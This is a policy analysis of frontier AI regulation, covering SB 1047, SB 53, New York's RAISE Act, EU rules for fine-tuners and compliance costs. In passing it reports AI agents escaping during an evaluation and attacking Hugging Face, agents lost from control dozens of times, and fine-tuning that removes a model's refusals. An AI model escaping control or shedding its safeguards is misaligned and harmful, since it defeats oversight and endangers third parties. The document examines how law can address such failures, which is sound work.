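Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a developer would have had to write a safety protocol before it began training. If they worked, the protocol's protections would have had to satisfy the developer's duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Critical harm" included mass casualties from a biological weapon and $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill would also have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed such a risk, or using it in-house for anything except training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance.

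An earlier version of the bill required "reasonable assurance" of safety. Opponents at Caltech objected that nobody could prove that every possible use of a model was safe. Brookings, a Washington think tank, points out that the bill expressly said reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty, and thinks the opponents' misreading probably helped to remove the standard. The final text required "reasonable care", the negligence-law test of what a sensible developer would have done in the circumstances.

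SB 1047 listed four considerations for a court applying that test, none of them conclusive:

- the quality of the developer's protocol
- how faithfully the developer followed it
- how it compared with the protocols of developers with comparably powerful models
- how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks

If four out of five such developers disconnected their test environments from the internet, the fifth would struggle to defend leaving its own connected. If all five stayed connected, each could cite the others' practice in its defense, though a court could still find the whole industry careless.

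The penalty for a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have reached 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and 30% for later violations. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, those penalties would be $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also have asked a court for an injunction before a disaster occurred.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, contained a similar ban. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* lists the ban under "strict liability", although a court would have had to decide which risks were unreasonable. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. If another person had caused the harm, the developer would have been responsible only if its activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was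 a foreseeable and probable result of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm.

The chapter amendments that Governor Hochul negotiated when she signed the act removed the ban. The act therefore allows a developer to release a model that its own testers consider very dangerous, as long as the developer's framework allows the release and the developer summarises the assessment honestly.

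A limit on release is a poor defence against harm that a model can do before release. Neither ban would clearly have covered the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents escaped during an evaluation and both texts exempted evaluations. SB 1047 exempted only "reasonable" ones, so California could have argued that a test with reduced safeguards and a flawed sandbox didn't qualify. The bill's duty of care was broader, since it began before training, but it also concerned only critical harm.

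### The EU's acceptance decision and the federal bill's emergency orders

The AI Act requires providers to mitigate systemic risks but sets no limit on the risk that may remain. Under the Code of Practice, the developer proposes that limit in its own acceptance criteria. The developer in the water-utility example could choose its 50% limit, but it would have to defend that choice to the AI Office in its framework and Model Report. The developer's decision is not final, because the Commission can restrict or recall a model.

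The FRONTIER Act would instead require the very largest developers it covers to have a licensed verifier assess whether their safeguards are adequate. But the sponsors' summary mentions no automatic consequence for a poor assessment. The verifier would have to refer a model to the Secretary of Commerce only if the verifier considered a catastrophic risk imminent.

The Secretary could then issue an emergency order suspending or restricting the model's development, release or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would expire after 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too imminent to wait. A final order would require a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it with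 a fresh finding. If a final order followed a provisional one, the Secretary could suspend a model for 135 days before needing to renew the order.

Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in the federal courts in Washington. Each violation of an order could cost up to $10 million a day, or $450 million over the full 45 days of a provisional order. Wilful violations would be crimes.

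These orders could apply to any frontier developer, including a start-up with no revenue. But only the largest developers would have a verifier who could warn the Secretary, who would otherwise depend on incident reports, employees and intelligence agencies. The orders would also be limited to risks that are "present or impending". A model that might help someone build a weapon in two years would probably not qualify, even though an order would be most useful before thieves or customers obtained the model. The bill would also make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

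### Anthropic drops a pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, which was similar to a release limit. A rewritten version without the pledge took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

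SB 53 was already in force and did not prevent this. A large developer that materially weakens its framework has to publish and justify the change, but nobody has to approve it. If a company keeps a voluntary policy separate from the framework it publishes under SB 53, it may not even have to justify changes to that policy.

Publication had some value here, because outsiders could compare the old and new policies and criticise the change. The new condition is also one of the better arguments for a binding standard, because a company that pauses alone may lose customers and researchers to a less careful rival. If the law required every developer to pause at the same level of danger, a careful company would lose much less by pausing, at least to rivals subject to the law.

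### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in early February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, although OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold.

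Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cyber risk, to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance". It said the safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said it believed the model lacked this ability. OpenAI also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the system card. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, which sponsored SB 53, said the wording did not look ambiguous to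 him.

A court could decide what the framework means by reading it, but deciding whether the model had long-range autonomy would be much harder, because OpenAI says it has no definitive way to measure this and relies on proxy tests. The Midas Project responded that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI treated the model as a high cyber risk even though it couldn't establish that it was one, but when it couldn't measure autonomy directly, it trusted its proxy tests and its experts' judgement that the model was safe in this respect.

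SB 53 has no rule for interpreting an ambiguous framework. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but they also tend to read penalty provisions narrowly, so the ambiguity could hurt or help OpenAI. The exemption for good-faith statements, which the California State Assembly lists among the late changes to the bill, would be more useful against a charge of misleading the public than against a charge of breaking the framework. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by rewriting one sentence. SB 53 would have allowed it to release the same model with the same safeguards if it had adopted clearer wording before the release and published it with a reason within 30 days.

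The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The public therefore couldn't tell whether an official had examined OpenAI's interpretation or agreed with it.

A similar argument followed the Hugging Face attack. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Calvin and the Midas Project's founder both thought the model involved had reached "Critical", the highest cyber level in OpenAI's framework. Calvin said the framework requires safeguards to be in place before development of such a model can continue. Here too, the company was the first to decide whether it had met its own condition for stopping work.

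### The case for disclosure

Supporters of disclosure laws argue that nobody yet knows enough to write good safety standards. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) favours SB 53's flexible requirements, whose details companies can work out as they establish best practices. On this view, published frameworks and test results give legislators the evidence they need to write better rules later.

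SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut down their models is a common example of regulating too soon. Critics called it technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, since a developer can't shut down copies others have downloaded. The final bill largely answered the second criticism by limiting the requirement to training and to copies under the developer's control. Still, legislators needed several attempts to define a fairly simple safeguard.

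Detailed rules can also go out of date quickly. Tran (2025), in *Governing Frontier AI*, observes that rules for a fast-moving technology are often outdated before anyone can implement them. If a law in early 2024 had required a particular filter on chatbots' answers, it would have done nothing about agents that broke out of a test two years later. A developer can revise its framework in days, but the California legislature may take a year to amend a statute. Tran names three opponents of SB 1047 who praised SB 53 as more balanced and realistic: the venture capitalist Martin Casado, the Harvard researcher Ben Brooks and the former White House adviser Dean Ball. OpenAI, Meta and Google still lobbied against SB 53.

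Published promises can also become evidence in court. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The complaint draws partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* contrasts OpenAI's public assurances of strict control and constant oversight with signs of escaped agents that the company allegedly ignored or missed. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. The company also points to the detailed reports it has published since the attack, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet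 ruled on the allegations.

The lawsuit is weaker support for SB 53 than for publication in general. Its caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and a misleading safety claim can violate unfair competition law even if no AI law required the company to make the claim. Much of the relevant information also came from outside OpenAI's public disclosures. The state says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, which is more than it had disclosed publicly.

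International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that California seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two named defendants would together owe $400,000, less than half of SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation. The state's requests for an injunction and for the company's profits from the alleged misconduct could matter far more than these penalties.

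### The case for a safety standard

Critics say a developer can satisfy disclosure laws by promising very little. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, describes SB 53's minimum as little more than adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and being honest about it. A more careful company also takes on more legal risk, because it makes more promises that it could fail to keep.

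Supporters of disclosure duties can answer that customers, investors and journalists will notice an empty framework and compare it with better ones. That puts real pressure on a company selling to banks or governments, but it works less well for risks that fall on third parties. Hugging Face, for instance, had no say in how OpenAI tested its agents, and a customer who is happy with a model may not care much about the small chance that it helps someone else build a weapon.

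For the same reason, critics object to letting the developer choose the level of risk. The company gets most of the profit from an early release, while strangers would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe. Bonta's public nuisance claim challenges this arrangement directly. He asks the court to find that the potential harm from OpenAI's testing outweighed the testing's social value, whether or not the company broke a promise. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) quotes his office as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable". If he wins on this claim, a judge will have applied a substantive safety standard that the legislature left out of SB 53.

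A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 also warns against waiting for better knowledge, because if capabilities rise suddenly, stronger evidence of danger may arrive too late for anyone to prepare. Supporters of disclosure reply that a standard nobody can apply consistently won't prevent a disaster either. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, objected on similar grounds even to the Illinois audit, saying the state had no established standards or qualified evaluators.

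The duty in SB 1047 partly avoids this problem. What counts as "reasonable care" changes with knowledge and industry practice, so legislators don't have to choose a benchmark score in advance. This leaves developers uncertain, since they may find out only in court that their precautions were inadequate. Disclosure laws leave plenty of uncertainty too, as the argument over OpenAI's wording showed. They also help courts apply a standard of care, which depends on comparing one developer's precautions with another's.

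Some companies that once resisted regulation now support specific duties. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring. Fortune (2026) quotes an expert who worries that the request could also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. The duty still makes sense, because it addresses a known failure without requiring anyone to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

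California could also reduce the incentive to be vague without choosing a level of acceptable risk. SB 1047 required protocols to be objective and detailed enough for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. If SB 53 had the same rule, a developer could still set the 50% limit for attacks on the water utility, but it would have to state the number, the test and what it would do if a model exceeded the limit. Some companies might respond by promising less, so the rule would work best alongside a short list of subjects on which every large developer must make a commitment, such as testing whether models can help make biological weapons and isolating dangerous models during tests.

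## When fine-tuners take on the original developer's duties

A safety commitment binds only the company that made it. If another firm downloads a model's weights and trains them further, the new model may behave quite differently, and the original developer can neither see nor change it. Most fine-tuning is for ordinary business purposes, such as teaching a model a hospital group's billing codes or training it to draft an insurer's claims letters. But the same technique can also train a model to stop refusing to help with a cyberattack.

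Legislators have to decide when a downstream modifier (anyone who changes a model that another developer trained) takes on duties of its own. If the duties apply too broadly, thousands of ordinary companies will have to follow rules written for frontier laboratories, but if they apply too narrowly, nobody may be responsible for the modified model's risks.

### How little compute a modification needs

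By the usual formula, fine-tuning all the parameters of a 400-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^7, or 2.4 × 10^19, operations. Training the same model on 15 trillion tokens takes 1.5 million times as many. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour, the fine-tuning takes about 17 chip-hours and costs about $50. A real project would cost more, because a model this large has to run across several chips and someone has to prepare the examples, but a small business or a determined hobbyist could still afford it.

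How much such a small run can achieve depends on what the modifier wants to change. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) notes that fine-tuning usually adjusts a model's general abilities without increasing them much. It estimates that fine-tuning produces a statistically significant improvement, of about 2%, once it uses 14.4% of the original training compute. The effect on narrow tasks can be much larger, and the paper's examples include Minerva, a model fine-tuned on mathematics with less than a tenth of the original compute.

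Removing a safeguard should take less work than adding an ability, because the model already has the ability and only has to stop refusing. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) classifies twenty ways to govern models in use and concludes that fine-tuning removes the enforcement measures inside a model, while those on the surrounding platform can persist. The paper draws on academic work and four vendors' documentation. It does not measure how much fine-tuning a particular model can withstand, so it supports the general concern but not a precise estimate of the work required.

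A developer therefore keeps much more control when customers fine-tune its model through an API, because it can inspect the training examples, filter the model's answers and close their accounts.

### The European one-third rule

The AI Act doesn't specify what kind of modification creates a new model or who must then comply, as the law firm Orrick notes in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, address both questions. The Commission's website still offered that version in May 2026.

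Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission (2025) treats a modification as an indication of such a change if it uses more than a third as much compute as was used to train the original model. The rule applies to actors who are separate from the original provider and not working on its behalf. If the original provider does the extra training itself or hires a contractor to do it, the Commission considers the result the same model.

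The Commission chose a fraction because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. Training on a trillion additional tokens takes 2.4 × 10^24 operations for a model with 400 billion parameters, but only 2.4 × 10^22 for one with 4 billion. Someone modifying the larger model would reach a fixed limit much sooner than someone modifying the smaller one, even if both used the same data for the same purpose.

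A firm that spends 4 × 10^24 operations modifying an open-weight model that took 5 × 10^25 to train has used 8% of the original compute. That is below the one-third threshold of about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, so the firm is not a provider under the numerical test.

The result changes if the firm cannot be expected to know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it. For a systemic-risk model, the Commission then uses a threshold of a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, and the firm becomes a provider. For other general-purpose models, the threshold is a third of 10^23. The same work on the same model can therefore carry very different duties depending on whether the firm can find out the original training compute.

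The fallback is less harsh than it looks, because a rough estimate of the original training compute is often enough. In this example, the firm stays below one third as long as the original training took at least 1.2 × 10^25 operations. If the model has 400 billion parameters, the firm needs only good evidence that the developer trained it on at least 5 trillion tokens. The true figure would be about 21 trillion, so an estimate of a quarter of that would still be high enough.

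A relative limit also has an odd effect for the largest models. A modifier could add 9 × 10^25 operations to a model trained with 3 × 10^26 and still be below the one-third limit. Another firm that trained a model from scratch with 1.1 × 10^25 would have every systemic-risk duty, despite using about an eighth as much compute as the modifier. The original provider remains responsible for its own model, but it may not know about the additional training.

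Several modifiers could also change a model substantially without any of them becoming a provider. If one company modifies a model using 20% of the original compute, and a second modifies the result using another 20%, neither has used more than a third. The Commission could still find the second company's version significantly different, but it would need a basis other than the numerical test.

### Small changes with large effects

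The compute test is a poor way to detect the removal of safeguards. The fine-tuning run described above used 2.4 × 10^19 operations, less than 1/100,000 of even the fallback threshold for systemic-risk models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* objects that downstream companies may find compute difficult to measure, and that modifications that need little compute can still have a significant effect on risk.

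The Commission could answer the second objection by applying its broader test, since one third of the original compute is only an indicative criterion and removing a model's refusals could plausibly change its systemic risk significantly. But the Commission's *General FAQ* tells companies that modifiers become providers only exceptionally, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. It adds that the guidelines aren't binding, that each case needs its own assessment, and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A firm that removed safeguards for $50 would have a good argument that the Commission had told it it wouldn't become a provider, but that defence might not succeed.

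The Commission's guidelines also treat control of the weights as an important factor in deciding who modified a model, for instance when a customer fine-tunes it through an API. The digital-policy site CADE, describing later answers from the AI Office in *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, reports that duties may shift with both the extent of the modification and operational control. An original developer that keeps the weights can't easily claim that it had no part in a customer's fine-tuning.

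The Commission gives systemic-risk duties to large-scale modifiers because, it argues, the original provider can't reasonably foresee how so much extra training will alter the risk. This suggests that the original provider should deal with smaller changes, since it should be able to foresee much of what happens below the one-third threshold. That is fair when a modifier removes refusals, which any developer releasing open weights should expect, but less fair when the modifier adds something unusual, such as unpublished laboratory records that help the model design a pathogen.

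### Which duties a new provider takes on

A modifier that becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model has fairly limited paperwork. Its technical documentation has to cover only the modification, and its copyright policy and public training summary have to cover only the data it used. For example, an insurer that adds a trillion tokens of claims records doesn't have to work out where the original developer got the other 15 trillion. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

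The duties for systemic-risk models are much broader. When the original model is in this class and the modifier crosses the compute threshold for modifications, the Commission presumes that the modified model's capabilities also match those of the most advanced models. The modifier then has the same duties as any other provider of a systemic-risk model, including notification and incident reporting. The FAQ describes duties after a significant modification as limited to documenting that modification, but the guidelines apply this limit only to the documentation and copyright duties.

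Evaluators could hardly test the modification alone; to find out whether a retrained model can break into a hospital network, for example, they have to test the whole model. They could save time by reusing the original developer's methods and comparing scores from before and after the modification, but the fine-tuning company would need access to both versions and enough information to repeat the tests. If the base model is open-weight, the company can at least obtain the original version.

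In its notification, the firm in the earlier example would report 4.0 × 10^24 operations if the fallback applied, since the Commission wants two significant figures. It could also claim the exception for models without systemic risk by arguing that its model no longer matches the most advanced ones. The Commission expects that standard to rise over time, so this argument might work for a firm that modified an older model. However, the firm can't rely on safeguards it has added, since the Commission regards those as managing systemic risk, not as evidence that the risk is absent. The firm's duties continue while the Commission considers the claim.

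### Information that should reach the modifier

Providers must prepare two sets of technical documents. One, which the AI Office can request, covers the computational resources used in training. The other is for companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. The FAQ's list for this second set includes intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture, parameters, and the type, origin and curation of the training data, but not training compute.

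The company that needs the compute figure to determine its legal status may therefore have no right to receive it. It can count the model's parameters once it has the weights, but it also needs to know how many tokens the developer trained it on. A modifier that only retrains a model and republishes the weights may not even be entitled to the second set of documents, because it is not building an AI system.

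The simplest improvement would be to require the original provider to publish its training compute. It has already estimated the figure for its notification to the Commission, so publishing it would take almost no work. Competitors might learn something about the developer's budget and methods, but an estimate rounded to one significant figure would reveal little more than outside researchers often work out. In the earlier example, the firm could see from "5 × 10^25" that it was far below one third.

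Modifiers also need safety information, which the compute figure doesn't provide. If the original developer knows that fine-tuning on innocuous chemistry questions weakens its model's refusals, it should tell any company planning to sell a chemistry tutor based on that model. The developer should not publish instructions for removing the safeguards, but it could tell modifiers which protections to retest after training. Modifiers should in turn tell the original developer about any dangerous ability they discover in their versions, because the original model may have it too.

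### Two readings of SB 53

California's SB 53 has no separate threshold for fine-tuners. It counts training compute cumulatively, including compute used for modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The definition leaves unclear whether someone who fine-tunes a model that already took 2 × 10^26 operations to train becomes a frontier developer.

On the broad reading, the modified model is a frontier model because its total compute is above 10^26, and anyone who fine-tunes it has "trained" it. A start-up that spent $50 on compute to fine-tune it would have to publish a release report and report critical safety incidents. A bank with $20 billion in revenue that did the same fine-tuning to make the model's letters more polite would be a large frontier developer and would need a safety framework. In Illinois, the bank might also have to hire an auditor every year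 from 2028.

The narrow reading counts only the compute the person used. The Future of Privacy Forum says the law targets entities that "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model. The statutory definition also requires the person to have used, or intend to use, enough computing power on the model to meet the threshold. The start-up used 2.4 × 10^19 operations, so it would have none of these duties.

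The narrow reading seems better. It gives proper weight to the words about what the person used, and it fits the legislature's stated wish to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The phrase "preceding foundation model" still has a purpose under this reading, because a developer often builds a new model on one of its own earlier models. But a lawyer could reply that the original run counts toward the threshold, and that the definition doesn't expressly say who must have performed it. *More on SB 53*, a commentary on Substack, lists third-party modifications among the points in the law that need clarifying.

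The narrow reading can also leave a model above the threshold with no frontier developer. Suppose one company trains an open-weight model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations and another adds 1 × 10^25. Training the finished model took 1.05 × 10^26 operations in total, but neither company has passed 10^26 alone. Only the broad reading makes the second company a frontier developer.

The table compares the two readings with the European numerical test, assuming that the modifier knows the original figure unless stated otherwise.

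| Original training compute | Modifier's compute | EU: modifier becomes a provider? | SB 53, broad reading: frontier developer? | SB 53, narrow reading: frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^24 | No | No | No |
| 5 × 10^25, but the modifier can't find or estimate it | 4 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| 9.5 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^25 | No | Yes | No |
| 2 × 10^26 | 2.4 × 10^19 | No | Yes | No |
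| 3 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^25 | No | Yes | No |
| 2 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

California's Department of Technology could use its yearly recommendations on the law's definitions to help resolve the ambiguity. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists factors relevant to this review, including whether people can determine that they are frontier developers, how complex it is to determine who and what the law covers, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The broad reading does badly on all three, because a fine-tuner may not know how much compute the original training used, and an outsider may not know either that amount or the amount used for fine-tuning.

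### Better ways to divide responsibility

Pistillo and Villalobos explain that under California's vetoed SB 1047, a fine-tuned version of a covered model would itself have counted as a covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. This fixed threshold avoids the European rule's odd results for very large models because it doesn't depend on how much compute the original developer used. The modifier that added 9 × 10^25 operations would have been covered if the fine-tuning also cost more than $10 million. But like the European rule, a fixed threshold would not cover someone who removes safeguards for $50.

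Lowering the fraction wouldn't help much either. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed that the United States count fine-tuning towards the 10^26 threshold in President Biden's executive order once the fine-tuning used more than 15% of the original compute. They wanted to stop developers from keeping a first run below the threshold and finishing training through fine-tuning. If the EU used 15% to decide when a modifier becomes a provider, the limit in the earlier example would fall to 7.5 × 10^24, and the firm that used 4 × 10^24 would still be below it. A limit low enough to cover safeguard removal that uses little compute would also cover almost everyone who fine-tunes a model.

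Testing directly whether a modification changed a model's risk would match the danger better than counting operations, but regulators would have to decide who must run the tests. If every modifier had to test for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, even an insurer fine-tuning a model for claims letters would need expertise that some model developers struggle to find. Regulators could limit the duty to companies that intentionally weaken a model's safeguards, or train it on hazardous material, and then make the result available to others. Those companies would know what they had done without counting operations. Regulators could require a focused risk assessment from them instead of the full set of duties for a systemic-risk model.

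Some firms have good reasons to weaken safeguards. A security company may want a model that doesn't refuse to analyse malicious code, and a poison-control centre may need frank answers about toxic chemicals. A focused assessment would let them explain who can use the model and what protections remain. A company that offers its model only to verified customers, with a filter outside the model, poses much less risk than one that posts the weights online.

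Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose "federated compliance" for modified general-purpose models and examine who is liable for them. Splitting the duties makes sense if each company answers for what it can control. The original developer can test the base model and warn modifiers about its weaknesses. The modifier can check the effects of its own training, and whoever runs the finished service can watch for misuse. After an accident, each could blame the others, so the law would need to assign every task to a named party.

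Ansari cites Williams and colleagues as arguing that voluntary guidance and duties on original developers should come before direct regulation of modifiers. That order would suit Europe for now, since the Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently exceed the one-third threshold. The Commission expects the number to grow as companies use more compute for modifications, and says its approach may change.

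Duties on modifiers will do little to stop people who want to cause harm, because someone who retrains a model to help with a terrorist attack won't notify the AI Office first. Only the original developer can plan for such misuse, and it must do so before it publishes the weights. An early version of California's SB 1047 took this approach. It would have let a developer claim a limited exemption from its duties only if it could give reasonable assurance that its model lacked hazardous capabilities, allowing for later modifications. According to a California State Assembly analysis, those modifications included removing safeguards, giving the model new tools or data, and combining it with other software.

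A duty to test likely modifications is more reasonable than a strict duty to foresee every one, which developers say nobody can do and which could in effect prohibit open weights. Before releasing a model, the developer could give a small team a fixed budget to remove its refusals and then repeat the tests for dangerous capabilities. A run like the one above would add only about $50 in computing to the cost of those tests. If the retrained version gives serious help with a biological weapon, the developer should assume that others will do the same retraining and keep the weights private.

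## Compliance costs and who bears them

A developer that already tests its models for dangerous capabilities can repeat those tests after a $50 retraining run at little extra cost. A company with no testers, lawyers or security team has to hire them first. The cost of complying therefore depends on both what the law requires and how much of that work the developer was already doing.

### How costs grow with a company

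Writing a safety framework, following changes in the law and running a channel for incident reports cost about the same in any company, whether it has one model or ten. Evaluations and release reports have to be repeated for each model. Security and monitoring cost more in a larger company, which has more staff, computers and copies of the weights to protect, but even the smallest company needs about five people to watch for alarms at all hours.

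The table shows estimated compliance costs for two hypothetical companies that follow the European Code of Practice. The estimates assume that an employee costs $200,000 a year and that outside experts charge $200 an hour. Three outside testers who each spend 20 days on each of the Code's four specified risks would together charge $384,000 per model.

| Yearly cost | Start-up: 60 staff, one new model, $20 million in revenue | Large developer: 6,000 staff, ten new models, $10 billion in revenue |
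|---|---|---|
| Framework, legal work and reporting channels (three employees) | $0.6 million | $0.6 million |
| Evaluations by outside testers | $0.4 million | $4 million |
| Security and monitoring (5 and 100 employees) | $1 million | $20 million |
| Total | $2 million | $24.6 million |
| Share of revenue | 10% | 0.25% |

The large developer spends 12 times as much on compliance as the start-up, but only a fortieth as much relative to revenue. The salaries and staff numbers are guesses, so the pattern is more reliable than the totals.

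The law causes only part of this spending. A start-up with a valuable model would probably employ some of the security staff anyway, and if it would have employed all five, the law adds only $1 million to its costs. Established developers have even less to add. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed (reproduced in a California Legislature floor analysis, 2025).

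The table also leaves out the cost of delay. Under the Code, finding an outside evaluator and completing the tests can take eight weeks. If a new model would bring in $1 million a week, a two-week delay would postpone revenue equal to the start-up's whole compliance budget. The American states don't make developers wait for anyone's tests or approval before releasing a model.

### What the laws cost the states

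California's official estimates for SB 53 cover the state's costs but not developers'. According to the California Legislature's floor analysis, Cal OES may need a few million dollars a year to handle incident reports and summaries of internal risks, plus a significant one-time sum to set up the reporting system. The Department of Technology may need hundreds of thousands of dollars a year to review the law's definitions. The Department of Justice would need at least a few hundred thousand dollars if it hired staff to enforce the law. These figures exclude the cost of planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster that SB 53 also proposes.

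Another California Legislature analysis, of an earlier text, put the Justice Department's costs in the low millions of dollars a year. Legislators later assigned incident reports to Cal OES and the review of definitions to the Department of Technology, so much of the apparent saving probably reflects costs that moved to other agencies.

California pays for all this from its General Fund. At an assumed $3 million a year, the cost would be less than ten cents per resident. The advocacy group Encode (2025), a sponsor of the bill, argued in August 2025 that a penalty won by the attorney general would more than cover the measure's costs. That became less likely a few weeks later, when legislators cut the maximum penalty.

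New York instead charges large developers for its regulator's work, for which the state has budgeted $10.4 million. Illinois has a similar charge. *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*, a summary by the law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary, describes "proportional fees" to cover the cost of administering and enforcing the act. If "proportional" means in proportion to revenue, the fees will be a small burden on companies that have just become large developers.

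The cost estimate that the European Commission published with its original AI Act proposal in 2021 is little help in estimating what providers of systemic-risk models pay to comply. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, which legislators added later.

### Estimates of developers' work

A notice in the US Federal Register (2024) proposed a reporting duty at 10^26 operations under President Biden's since-rescinded executive order, and estimated how much work it would create. Anyone planning to train a model above the threshold within six months, or to acquire a very large computing cluster, would have had to notify the Department of Commerce every quarter and then answer questions about their training plans, security and safety tests within 30 days. A company that trained one large model and then stopped would still have had to file a statement in each of the next seven quarters.

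The department estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year for the whole industry. It thought between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and described all of them as well-resourced technology companies. The notice doesn't break down the hours by task, so outsiders can't tell which steps the department expected to take longest.

*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) divides the 5,000 hours among 15 companies and gets 333 hours each. This is the lowest average consistent with the department's numbers. If only five companies had qualified, the average would have been 1,000 hours. Rinehart writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation.

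Rinehart reports that the US Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) all told the department that 5,000 hours was much too low. Peko Wan, who runs a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency, suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each company, or roughly 2,900 to 4,100 hours at $200 an hour. She was not describing a frontier developer's records, and the trade groups had an interest in a high figure, but official estimates of this kind have been unreliable. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office found one estimate that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

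Rinehart asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours compliance would take. He concludes that official projections may be too optimistic. That conclusion is reasonable for California's privacy rules, which he tested in the same way, but it is weakly supported for the federal rule. For that rule, Grok's estimate was close to the official average, ChatGPT's was lower, and only Claude's was much higher.

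*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) uses a similar method for New York's RAISE Act. The models' estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. The table converts the first-year figures to money.

| Rule and source of the estimate | Hours per company, first year | Cost at $200 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Federal reporting rule, official total divided among 15 companies | 333 | $67,000 |
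| Same rule, ChatGPT | 280 | $56,000 |
| Same rule, Grok | 380 | $76,000 |
| Same rule, Claude | 1,140 | $228,000 |
| RAISE Act as of June 2025, lowest | 1,070 | $214,000 |
| RAISE Act as of June 2025, highest | 2,810 | $562,000 |

These numbers are rough, even for compliance forecasts. The chatbots had no records from a company that had complied with a frontier law, because no such law was in force. Rinehart calls the estimates "heroic" and treats them as a gut check. Brief interviews with compliance staff at three developers would probably be more informative.

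The RAISE Act has also changed since Rinehart ran the test. He listed regular outside audits and the ban on unreasonably risky releases among its duties, but the amended act includes neither. The amendments added registration and summaries of internal risks, which should take much less time than an audit. His figures are therefore probably too high for the paperwork that large developers will face in 2027, although they may leave out the computing and specialist staff needed for serious tests.

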